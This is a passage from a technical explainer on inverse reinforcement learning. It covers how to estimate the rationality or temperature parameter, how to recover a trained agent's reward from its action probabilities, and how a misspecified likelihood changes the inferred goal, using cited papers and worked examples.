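- **The logged entropy weight.** If the agent came close to the soft optimum, β is 1/α. The observer can then hold β at that value and infer the reward in the units used in training.
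- **A normalised reward class.** Without either number, the observer can adopt a convention, such as making all rewards lie between 0 and 1. β then has a meaning only relative to that convention.

Theoretical work often assumes that the observer knows the entropy weight. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, lists it as known. This assumption is reasonable for a soft actor-critic agent with complete logs, but much less reasonable for a PPO agent that may have stopped training far from its fixed point.

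Virk and colleagues assume that the reward belongs to a normalised class, in which each reward is a weighted sum of known features and the weight vector has a known length. Their method first estimates the weights divided by the temperature, then uses the length to separate the two. If the estimated ratio is (3, 4) and the weight vector must have length 1, the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the temperature is 0.2, so β = 5. An error in the assumed length changes the temperature by the same factor but doesn't change the proportions between the weights. In simulations, the error in the estimated proportions stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The method can't work for an agent that acts uniformly at random, because either indifference or extreme noise could produce that behaviour.

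Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, 2024) instead rescale the inferred rewards to a known range. They explain that some such step is necessary because the assumed temperature determines how far apart the inferred rewards are. The higher the temperature, the larger the differences in reward must be to explain an agent's choices, and near zero, tiny differences are enough.

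Some normalisations leave the scale of the reward undetermined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the average reward in each state, or the reward of one anchor action, but sets the temperature to 1 and treats the scale as known. Suppose an observer knows only that door A gives a reward of 1, and sees a Boltzmann-rational agent choose it 62% of the time. Door B could be worth 0.9 with β = 5, or 0.5 with β = 1. To determine β, the observer needs to know a difference in value between two actions.

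### Fitting β to a known reward

When the reward is known, the Boltzmann-rational log-likelihood of a record of actions is

log P(actions | β) = Σ_t [ βQ*(s_t,a_t) − log Σ_a exp(βQ*(s_t,a)) ]

*The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) gives the first derivative of the second term with respect to β as the average value under the softmax, and the second derivative as the variance. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore the value of the agent's actions minus the average value under the softmax in the same states. Its curvature is the negative of the variance, so it can't be positive. This makes the log-likelihood concave, so a search that climbs it can't get stuck on a lower peak.

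In the soft-optimal model the soft action values themselves change with β, but the result is almost as simple. Each action's log-probability is β(Q_soft − V_soft). Averaged over episodes without discounting, the soft values of all later states cancel, leaving

E_π[ Σ_t log π_β(a_t|s_t) ] = β E_π[return] − β V_soft(s₀)

MacDermott and colleagues show that this is concave in β and that its slope is the agent's expected return minus the model's. They use the slope to find the β behind their goal-directedness score:

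1. Choose a starting value for β and a step size.
2. Solve the soft-optimal recursion for the known reward with α = 1/β, and turn the soft action values into a policy.
3. Calculate the expected return of this policy and subtract it from the agent's expected return.
4. Multiply the difference by the step size and add it to β.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

In a single decision between actions worth 1 and 0, an agent that takes the better one 80% of the time has an expected return of 0.8. At β = 0 the model's return is 0.5, which is 0.3 below the agent's, so a step size of 4 moves β to 1.20. The model's return is now 0.77, and the next two steps move β to 1.33 and 1.37. The search approaches ln 4, about 1.39, where the model also takes the better action 80% of the time.

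If the agent is optimal, the estimate of β grows without limit, although the model's predictions still converge. Searching for β takes much less computation with the Boltzmann-rational model, because Q* doesn't depend on β and the observer has to solve for Q* only once.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's reward may still be able to estimate β from behavior under other, known rewards. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) call this calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They ask a person to act on a reward function the experimenter chose, fit β to the person's behavior, and then use that β to infer an unknown reward from the same person. They concede that giving a person a reward function is difficult. Giving one to a program only takes a training run. The observer can train new agents with the same algorithm and settings on several known rewards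 of similar scale, and fit β to each agent's behavior. If the estimates differ widely, no single value will transfer to the original agent.

### Why nearly deterministic agents need long records

For two actions whose values differ by g, the standard error of β after n independent choices is approximately

1 / ( g √(n p(1 − p)) )

where p is the probability of the better action. With g = 1, a standard error of 0.2 takes about 156 choices if the agent takes the better action 80% of the time, and about 2,500 if it does so 99% of the time. At 99.99% it takes about 250,000.

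Almost all the information about β comes from the agent's mistakes. The observer expects to see about 31 of them in the first case and 25 in each of the others, and an agent that rarely makes mistakes takes a long time to make that many.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because an error of 0.2 matters less for the 99% agent, whose β is 4.6, than for the 80% agent, whose β is only 1.4. If the observer wants the same relative precision for both, about 14%, the formula gives a requirement of only 230 choices for the 99% agent. But the formula assumes that the record contains a reasonable number of mistakes, and there is a 10% chance that 230 choices would contain none, in which case the best estimate of β would be infinite.

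A record without mistakes still gives a lower bound on β. If an agent takes the better action 100 times out of 100, an observer can rule out values of β below about 3.5 with 95% confidence, because an agent with a lower β would make at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. The observer can also look for choices between actions that are closer in value. For a given β, a choice between two actions is most informative when their values differ by about 2.4/β, at which point the agent takes the better one 92% of the time. For the 99% agent, that difference is 0.52, and each such choice gives about twice as much information as one with a difference of 1.

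All of this assumes that choices are independent. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value under a fixed network repeats its mistakes, so 2,500 visits to one state may provide no more information than a single visit.

### Estimating β and the reward together

If the observer knows neither β nor the reward, a Bayesian approach can estimate both and keep track of the uncertainty. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give a prior to each and sample from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step draws a candidate reward function and a candidate β from their priors, solves for Q*, and computes the likelihood of the agent's actions under the resulting softmax. If the likelihood is higher than that of the current pair, the candidate replaces it. If it is lower, the candidate replaces it with a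 probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. Over many steps, the pairs that the algorithm keeps come to follow the posterior. (The printed pseudocode also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior, so anyone implementing the method should follow the derivation.)

Their prior on expected rewards runs from 0 to 1, which fixes the scale. Their prior on β is a gamma distribution with mean 1, which gives β > 5 a probability of only 0.7%. This prior is a poor choice for trained agents, whose β can easily reach 100 on this scale. A prior uniform in log β between wide limits would be safer.

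Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on simulated softmax agents in random environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs. The best policy for the inferred reward did better under the true reward than the agent's own noisy policy and beat three earlier methods. They didn't report how accurately the sampler recovered β, and the agents followed exactly the model the method assumes.

The method takes a lot of computation because it must solve the environment again for every new candidate. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used 10,000 samples, with 2,000 steps of burn-in. Because the candidates are drawn directly from the prior, the algorithm also rejects nearly all of them when the record is long or the reward has many parameters. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces sampling with a faster approximation that scales to Atari games, but it needs a fixed β and leaves joint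 estimation to future work.

The problem becomes easy again when there are only a few candidate rewards, because the observer can solve for Q* once per reward and reuse it at every β. For the observer who saw seven Bs and three As in the two-room world, the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with β = 5 gave hall-best a probability of 88%. That probability would be 60% with β = 1 and 99.97% with β = 20. An observer who considers these three values equally likely beforehand should average the likelihoods over them, which gives hall-best a probability of 78%. The data also lower the probability of β = 20 from a third to 14%, because an agent with such a high β would rarely split its choices seven to three.

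### What a single β hides

Any departure from the best action lowers the estimate of β, whatever the cause. For example, an agent with β = 10 almost never errs when choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1. If it also picks at random 2% of the time, it takes the worse action 1% of the time, and the fitted β drops to 4.6. Adding the rate of random choices to the model as a second parameter would separate the two effects if the data include decisions with different gaps in value.

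*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a language-model agent's preferences together with five other parameters: β, a rate of random lapses, a tendency to repeat the previous action, a discount factor and a probability of planning only one step ahead. Tested on agents with 24 different persona instructions in three games that set private gain against the common good, the model predicted held-out choices better than restricted versions and a model of optimal planning. Parameters fitted in one game also helped to predict choices in the others. However, because the model allows so many explanations for a bad move, an observer needs to see the agent in varied situations to tell them apart.

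Sharpness can also change during training. Suppose half of a record comes from an early checkpoint that takes the better of two actions 60% of the time, and half from a late one that does so 99% of the time. With a value difference of 1, the right values of β are 0.4 and 4.6, but the pooled estimate is 1.4, which describes neither checkpoint. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a constant β doesn't model learning or exploration. The paper instead models a learner as a softmax over reward estimates that approach the truth over time, and notes that β would have to grow towards infinity to represent exploration that dies out.

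If the observer knows which actions came from which checkpoint, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate β for each checkpoint and one shared reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar with two sets of human demonstrations, recorded before and after the robot asked the person to attend to particular features. If the checkpoint labels are missing, a mixture model may recover them. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) pairs every candidate reward with every candidate temperature and assumes that each trajectory came from one pair. Sharing the reward across checkpoints matters because a change in reward would mean that the agent's goal had changed, while a change in β would not.

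β can vary between states too, as it does for policy-gradient agents that visit some states more often than others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets it do so for human drivers and other demonstrators, on the grounds that states are often the best available sign of when a situation becomes noisy or unfamiliar. For a trained agent, the observer could make β a simple function of how often training visited the state, which adds only one or two parameters.

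### Sampler temperature

The software that runs an agent can change its sharpness after training. Many programs that sample from a policy network divide its scores by a sampler temperature T, so the agent acts according to

π_T(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T divides all the network's log-odds by T. At T = 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an action become 16 to 1, and the fitted β doubles. As T goes to zero, the agent's policy approaches argmax. The observer should multiply the recorded log-odds by T before estimating anything about training.

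For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the sampling temperature T also rescales the reference term. In the earlier example with two answers, the true reward difference was 2.00 in units of λ. If the observer samples the trained model at T = 0.5 but uses the reference model's probabilities at T = 1, the log-ratios differ by 1.80. If both models run at T = 0.5, they differ by 4.00. When a response has many tokens, the sampler applies T to each token separately, so the odds between whole responses don't follow the formula exactly. Scoring responses with the unmodified probabilities is safer.

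The temperature in an experiment on trained agents can come from the experimenters rather than from training. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recorded its demonstrations in a lunar-landing game and a driving simulator, using value networks trained with a relative of DQN. Such an agent would normally take its highest-valued action, but the experimenters sampled actions from a softmax, with β = 3 in one task and β = 5 in the other, and gave the inference method the same β for each task. The method's good results on these tasks are therefore not evidence that value-based training produces softmax behaviour.

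### How much harm a wrong β does

Overestimating β generally causes a larger misfit than underestimating it. For the agent with β = 1.39, which chooses the better of two actions 80% of the time, a model with half the right β has a misfit of 0.04 nats per decision, while one with double the right β has a misfit of 0.11. Underestimating β for this agent can never raise the misfit above 0.19 nats, the value for a uniform model, but overestimating it can raise the misfit without limit, because a very sharp model gives the agent's mistakes almost no probability. With ten times the right β, the misfit is 2.3 nats.

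*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested how assuming the wrong β affects inference in gridworlds. It tried every combination of true and assumed β from four values, ranging from almost random to almost optimal behaviour, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. It compared how much probability the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action in held-out states. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. With more demonstrations, assuming the correct value mattered more, but slightly underestimating β still did less harm than overestimating it.

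Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulated human feedback, using a different measure, the reward a robot loses by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one. They compared a fitted β, a default of 1 and the true value. When the simulated person was very noisy, so that the default was far too high, the fitted value did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. A default that was too low did less damage. They argue that overestimating β does more harm because a high assumed β makes the robot confident after little evidence, and because each mistake lowers the likelihood of the true reward exponentially in β.

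They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to extreme rewards, but not with people who were too optimistic. Even when it helped, it often did much worse than inference with the correct model of the bias. A stable estimate of β also does not guarantee a correct reward. For some short-sighted people, the softmax fitted closely and β barely varied between reward functions, but inference still went wrong because many rewards fitted equally well.

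In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four reward functions and used the fitted value to infer a fifth. Using it improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control interface was slippery. It made little difference to inference from comparisons between two routes, which people answered almost perfectly.

Erring toward a low β is fairly safe for learning which actions an agent prefers, but it exaggerates how strongly the agent prefers them. If the observer assumes half the true β for a softmax agent, every inferred difference in value doubles. Ghosal and colleagues argue that if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward has the highest possible likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. But their proof omits the softmax denominator, and the argmax agent that always took door A is a counterexample, because a fixed β made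 its small preference look large.

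## Using exact action probabilities

An observer with a copy of the agent's policy network can get the exact probability of every action in any state with a single query. Without the network, the observer has to estimate these probabilities from the agent's behavior, which takes many samples for rare actions. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.001, the observer needs about 3,000 visits to the state for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate its probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

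### Replacing the likelihood with a divergence

With a record of actions, the observer scores a candidate reward R by the probability it gives to what the agent did. With exact probabilities, the observer can average over everything the agent might do:

misfit(R) = Σ_s w(s) Σ_a π(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log m_R(a|s)]

Here m_R is the policy that the assumed model predicts for R, and the weights w(s) add up to 1. The misfit is the KL divergence per decision used earlier to measure fit. The reward with the smallest misfit is the one that would have the highest likelihood given an unlimited record of decisions with states in the proportions w(s).

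The observer can choose any weights, but the agent's own visit frequencies can make the model easier to fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies soft-optimal models whose reward is a linear combination of known features. Its results imply that weighting by visit frequencies makes minimising the misfit a convex problem for these models, so a search can't get stuck on a poor solution. Maximising the ordinary likelihood of a finite sample may not be a convex problem if the environment involves chance.

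An exact distribution gives as much information as infinitely many samples, so the observer has to choose how many decisions the queries count as. Suppose two candidate rewards have misfits of 0.010 and 0.012 nats. If the queries count as 1,000 decisions, the odds are about 7 to 1 for the first reward. If they count as a million, the odds are e²⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which is far too high when neither reward fits exactly. One rough way to choose the number is to train several agents with different random seeds and measure how much their policies differ. If they typically differ by 0.01 nats, it is reasonable to count the queries as about 100 decisions, which gives odds of only 1.2 to 1.

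### From probabilities to values to rewards

For a soft-optimal agent, a difference in log-probability is a difference in soft action value:

α [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = Q_soft(s,a) − Q_soft(s,b)

In the two-room world with α = 0.2, the soft-optimal agent takes door B 70.8% of the time and door A 29.2%. One query in the start room is therefore enough to calculate that B's soft action value is higher than A's by 0.2 × log(70.8/29.2), or 0.177. This difference is the hall's entropy bonus of 0.277 minus the 0.1 in reward that the agent loses by going through B, so it isn't a difference in reward alone.

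Getting from values to rewards takes an extra assumption, because many rewards fit any one policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a method called GenPQR (generalised policy-to-Q-to-reward) for observers who know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The simplest version needs the reward g(s) of one anchor action b(s) in each state. With the entropy weight written out, the steps are:

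1. Record α log π(a|s) for every state and action.
2. Solve Q̂(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q̂(s′,b(s′))]. This is an ordinary evaluation of the policy that always takes the anchor action, with the log-probabilities in place of rewards.
3. Set r(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b(s)) + g(s).

Suppose the observer knows that door A gives a reward of 1 and that one of the hall doors gives 0.9. Each hall door has a probability of 25%, so Q̂ is 0.2 log 0.25 − 0.9 = −1.177 for all four, and step 3 gives each of them a reward of 0.9. In the start room, Q̂ is −1.246 for A and −2.246 for B. The reward for going through B is therefore −2.246 + 1.246 + 1 = 0, which is correct.

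If the observer had wrongly believed that the hall door gives 0.5, the method would have returned 0.5 for every hall door and 0.4 for B, and these values would fit the policy just as well. For an agent that isn't soft-optimal, such as the Boltzmann-rational one, the method returns a spurious toll on B even with the correct anchors.

In tests on a simulated environment with continuous states, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns mainly from times when the agent takes the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. Both methods started from the same policy, estimated from samples, so these tests don't measure the benefit of querying the agent's exact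 probabilities.

The paper's error bound gives some idea of that benefit. It is the sum of an error from solving for Q̂ and an error from estimating log π, with the second multiplied by at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but exact probabilities remove the log π term. An observer who can simulate the environment can then make the remaining error small.

### The log-policy as a stand-in reward

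We can answer some questions without an anchor, such as which of two policies has the higher value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that, for a soft-optimal agent, using the log-policy as the reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as using the true reward, provided the environment's dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

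In the two-room world, α log π is −0.246 for door A, −0.069 for door B and −0.277 for each hall door. Adding these values along each path gives −0.246 for the path through A and −0.346 for each path through B and the hall. The path through A scores 0.1 higher, exactly as it does under the true reward, even though the agent usually goes through B.

The result fails when the dynamics change. Suppose door B leads to the hall only half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. B is then worth −0.069 − 0.277/2 = −0.208 under the log-policy, which makes it better than A by 0.04. But its value under the true reward is at most 0.45, which is worse than A by 0.55.

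Removing actions doesn't cause this problem. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy predict the same behavior when the agent has fewer actions to choose from. For example, with three hall doors bricked up, the log-policy correctly predicts that a soft-optimal agent will take A 62% of the time.

### How quickly estimates from samples converge

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* works out how much data the same kind of recovery needs when the observer can't query the policy. The method fits a policy by maximum likelihood, then picks the compatible reward with the smallest mean square. If states have d dimensions and the soft action values have smoothness k (roughly, k bounded derivatives), the squared error in the reward shrinks as N^(−2k/(d+2k)), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed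 decisions. With k = 2, halving the typical error takes about 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in ten. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this exponent without further assumptions.

Restricting the reward helps a great deal. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, so halving the error takes four times the data in any number of dimensions. The rate also holds if the agent isn't soft-optimal, but the estimate then converges to the reward that fits best under the incorrect soft-optimal model. Neither more data nor exact action probabilities can correct this.

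Other restrictions, such as assuming that the true reward is zero almost everywhere, can be fragile. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that even small errors in an estimated policy can destroy this pattern, so its method searches for rewards that fit some policy within the estimate's margin of error. Exact probabilities remove the sampling error but not the errors left by training, so an observer may still need to allow a margin for a trained agent.

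### Recovering the reward from two environments

If the observer has no anchor, a second environment can take its place. Let π₁ and π₂ be soft-optimal policies for the same reward in two environments with the same states and actions. The formula for the rewards compatible with a policy has to give the same answer for both:

α log π₁(a|s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] + v₁(s) = α log π₂(a|s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

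With n states and k actions, this is nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the soft values v₁ and v₂. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a, and stack the blocks

[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

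for all the actions. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler: the matrices T(a₁) − T(a), stacked for all the other actions a, must have rank n − 1.

For example, suppose an agent moves between two places, West and East. At each step it chooses where to be next, and it gets a reward of 1 for each step it starts in East. Both rows of the matrix T(West) − T(East) are (1, −1), so its rank is 1, which is n − 1. Two discount factors are therefore enough.

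With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, a soft-optimal agent chooses East 62% of the time from either place. A reward of 0.5 for choosing East, wherever the agent is, would produce the same policy. The two rewards lead to different predictions in other environments. In the last column of the table, a quarter of all moves end at the wrong place.

| Reward | Chooses East, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.5, unreliable moves |
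|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in East | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 for choosing East | 62% | 62% | 62% |

When γ = 0, only the immediate reward affects the agent's choices, so if it chooses both options equally often, they must give the same immediate reward. The log-odds of 0.5 at γ = 0.5 must then come from a difference in future value. Dividing it by γ shows that East's soft value is higher by 1, and substituting this into the formula gives a reward of 1 for being in East.

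The discount factors shouldn't be too close together, because in this example an error in the log-odds grows by a factor of about 1/(γ₂ − γ₁) when the observer solves for the soft values. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.02 with discount factors of 0 and 0.5, but 1 with discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51. More generally, Cao and colleagues note that the equations need to be well conditioned, which one can measure by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. If the dynamics are estimated, small errors can also give a matrix full rank by accident. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition is safe from such errors if the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix.

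In the paper's experiments, the condition held for all 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-square grid when the chance of a random move was 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other. The condition always fails when the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, because a bonus for sunny days never affects a choice. In a grid with wind, no number of agents was enough to identify the reward, but a reward recovered from four agents was good enough to train an optimal agent for new wind patterns.

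### Testing the soft-optimal model

The same equations can show that the model is wrong. If they have no solution, the two agents can't both be soft-optimal for the same reward. There are nk − (2n − 1) more constraints than are needed to determine the reward (201 more for the 100-square grid), so the equations for two arbitrary policies will usually have no solution.

In the world with West and East, the only spare constraint is that changing the discount factor must shift the log-odds of choosing East by the same amount in both places, because the shift depends only on how much more valuable East is as a destination.

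Suppose moving now costs 0.2. When γ goes from 0 to 0.5, a soft-optimal agent's log-odds of choosing East rise by 0.53 in both places. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 stays where it is 95% of the time when γ = 0, and chooses East 95% of the time from either place when γ = 0.5. Its log-odds of choosing East rise by 5.9 in West and don't change in East, so no reward fits both policies at any α.

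A Boltzmann-rational agent passes this test. With β = 1, its log-odds rise by 0.6 in both places, and the observer infers a reward of 1.14, instead of 1, for being in East. The problem also occurs in larger worlds. If only the discount factor changes, and only between two values, any agent that chooses by a softmax over the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state will pass, whichever state values it uses. This includes an agent at the fixed point of PPO's one-step entropy bonus.

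To tell these agents apart, the observer can add a third discount factor, change the dynamics or remove some actions. Removing actions is the simplest, because all compatible rewards then lead to the same prediction, so the observer doesn't have to identify the reward first. This is why the observer could identify the Boltzmann-rational agent by bricking up the hall doors.

A trained agent will never satisfy the equations exactly, so a practical version of the test would find the single reward with the smallest total misfit across the environments, then compare that misfit with the differences between agents trained in the same environment with different seeds. A misfit well above those differences is evidence against the soft-optimal model. If training tuned α automatically, the two runs probably ended with different values, and the equations for each policy need that policy's α.

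### Whether a fixed network counts as optimal in both environments

The test is fair only if the agent is also close to soft-optimal in the second environment. Retraining the agent there to meet this condition requires access to the training reward. Someone with that access can use the test to choose a likelihood, but has little need for the test to discover the reward.

An observer with only a finished network can change the environment but not the discount factor, which was fixed during training. If the network's action probabilities stay the same after the environment changes, the test gives a misleading result. Suppose the agent was trained in the world with West and East at γ = 0.5, without a moving cost, and the observer then makes a quarter of its moves end at the wrong place. A retrained agent would choose East 56% of the time, but the fixed network still chooses it 62% of the time.

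The equations now have an exact solution, with r = α log π and both soft values equal to zero. The rank condition holds for this pair of environments, so the solution is unique up to a constant. The observer would conclude, from apparently perfect evidence, that the agent gets 0.5 for choosing East. Any network that doesn't respond to the change also gives an exact solution of this form, whatever its noise model. Cao and colleagues note that a constant value function amounts to assuming a myopic agent. If the recovered soft values are nearly the same in every state, the observer should therefore suspect that the network hasn't responded to the change, especially if the agent's task clearly requires planning.

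A failed test is also ambiguous, because a network that adapts only partly to a new environment can fail even if it was exactly soft-optimal in its training environment.

One solution is to use variation that was already part of training. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single agent that adapts as its environment changes. A network trained on many versions of a task, with the version visible in its input, would approximate such an agent. Time limits can also provide the variation. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant in a single environment from a policy that depends on the number of steps left. This requires that the reward doesn't depend on time, that the observer knows the reward at the end, and that the actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

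In the world with West and East, without discounting or a moving cost, a soft-optimal agent chooses East 50% of the time on the last step and 73% of the time on the step before. An agent with a reward of 0.5 for choosing East would choose it 62% of the time on both steps. The observer can tell the two agents apart by changing the clock in the network's input, without retraining the network.

### Probabilities that say little about value

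Querying the network gives its exact action probabilities, but training may have had little influence on the very small ones. Suppose the soft-optimal probability of a bad action is 0.001 and the network gives it 0.000001. An observer who infers soft action values from the network's probabilities would underestimate this action's value by α log 1000, or 6.9α. The error lowers the agent's training objective by only about 0.001α, so training does almost nothing to correct it. Policy gradients also update an action's score in proportion to its probability. The log-odds between two rare actions may therefore mostly reflect the network's initial weights, or side effects of updates to other actions.

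Errors of this kind barely affect the KL divergence, because it weights each log-probability by the agent's own probability. They affect GenPQR much more, because it uses the log-probabilities directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* recommends keeping estimated probabilities away from zero, where their logarithms are unstable. An observer with exact probabilities has a different reason to do this, which is to avoid inferring exactly how much worse the rare actions are. With a floor of 0.001, for example, the observer would infer only that any rarer action is worse by at least some amount.

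States that the agent never reached in training raise a similar problem. The network still returns action probabilities for them, but nothing in training made those probabilities depend on the reward. Querying states from the agent's own episodes, or states a few steps away from them, is safer.

Truncated sampling can turn small probabilities into zeros. If a program keeps only the 50 most likely actions and rescales their probabilities, every other action gets probability zero, which in a Boltzmann model implies that it is infinitely bad. The ratios between the remaining probabilities are still correct, so the observer can use those and ignore the zeros. The unmodified scores are better if they are available.

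Querying a Gaussian policy returns a mean and a spread. The log-density is a parabola whatever the true action values are, so differences in log-density far from the mean reflect the choice of a Gaussian more than the agent's goal.

An argmax agent returns only the name of its preferred action, and querying it a million times adds nothing. But if the agent is a DQN, the observer can read its action values and doesn't need a noise model. Rearranging the training target gives

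r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max_a′ Q(s′,a′)]

In the two-room world, a fully trained network would give door B a value of 0.9 and the best action in the hall a value of 0.9, so the inferred reward for B is 0. Unlike recovering rewards from a policy, this method leaves no free function of the state. If every value is within d of the correct one, every inferred reward is within (1 + γ)d of the correct one. The values of rarely tried actions can still be far off, for much the same reason that their probabilities can.

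### Language models behind an interface

Someone who can run a language model directly can compute the log-probability of any response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If training included a KL penalty, the log-ratio to the reference model replaces the log-probability in these calculations.

Before planning an analysis, an observer who can reach the model only through a provider's interface should check the current documentation to see whether the interface returns log-probabilities, and for how many tokens at each position. The observer should also check whether these are computed before or after the sampler applies temperature and truncation, and whether the interface can score text that the observer supplies. If it can't, the observer can get probabilities only for responses the model generates.

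A short list of likely tokens is still useful. If the interface returns the five most likely tokens and their probabilities add up to 98%, every other token has a probability of at most 2%, and no higher than the fifth token's. This puts a lower limit on how much more likely the top tokens are than the rest, although it doesn't show how the rest rank among themselves.

The probability of a token may also differ from the probability of an action. "Left" and "go left" can mean the same move, so the observer has to add up the probabilities of all the phrasings of that move. If the model reasons before it answers, the observer still has to sample many runs, especially to measure rare actions.

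## How a wrong likelihood changes the inferred goal

Knowing an agent's exact action probabilities removes sampling error, but an observer can still infer the wrong reward by assuming the wrong likelihood, which is the model of how the agent's reward leads to its policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which mistakes in the likelihood are harmless. In its setting, the observer knows the policy exactly and looks for any reward function that reproduces it under the assumed model.

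### Two standards for the inferred reward

The optimal-policy standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The ranking standard is stricter and requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order by expected reward.

Two rewards can share an optimal policy and still rank other policies differently. Suppose that door A in the two-room world gives a reward of 1, one hall door gives 0.9 and the other three give 0.5. A policy that always takes the best hall door earns 0.9. A policy that takes A 85% of the time and one of those three doors otherwise earns an average of 0.925. If the three doors gave 0 instead of 0.5, A would still be the best choice, but the second policy would average only 0.85 and rank below the first. The ranking standard therefore matters to an observer who wants to compare imperfect policies or predict which of two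 losses an agent would rather accept.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of three changes:

- multiplying the whole reward by a positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state

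Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. The function v in Cao and colleagues' formula allows the same change to the reward.

### What each model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | Only a wrong β |
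| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Only a wrong α |
| Argmax | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |

An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational infers that Q* is log π(a|s)/β plus a constant that depends only on the state, so the action with the highest inferred value is always the agent's most likely action. If that action is the best one under the true reward in every state, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies.

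For the argmax model, Skalse and Abate assume that the agent takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time. Each possible set of best actions then corresponds to one group of rewards with the same optimal policies, so if the agent departs from the model in any way, the observer will place some reward in the wrong group. In the two-room world, if the agent always used the same hall door, the observer would conclude that the other three were worse.

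The theorems allow the assumed β to be wrong by a different factor for each reward function, as long as the agent has one β for all states. This matters for soft actor-critic agents with automatic tuning, because their final α depends on the reward. If such an agent reaches the soft optimum, an observer who assumes a soft-optimal model with the wrong α still recovers the right ranking. The earlier experiments in which a wrong β did harm used finite records, which the theorems don't cover.

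### Epsilon-greedy and soft-optimal agents

Under a Boltzmann-rational likelihood, an exact epsilon-greedy agent meets the optimal-policy standard if it splits ties evenly, but it fails the ranking standard either way. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent chooses a single best action 37 times as often as each of the others. The observer therefore infers the same value gap of 3.6/β in every state with a single best action, whatever the true gap is.

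Suppose an agent passes once through a state with a true gap of 1.0 and once through a state with a true gap of 0.1. A policy that errs 20% of the time only in the large-gap state loses 0.2, and one that always errs only in the small-gap state loses 0.1. Under the inferred reward, both gaps are 3.6/β, so the first policy loses 0.72/β and the second loses 3.6/β, which makes the first look better even though it is worse under the true reward.

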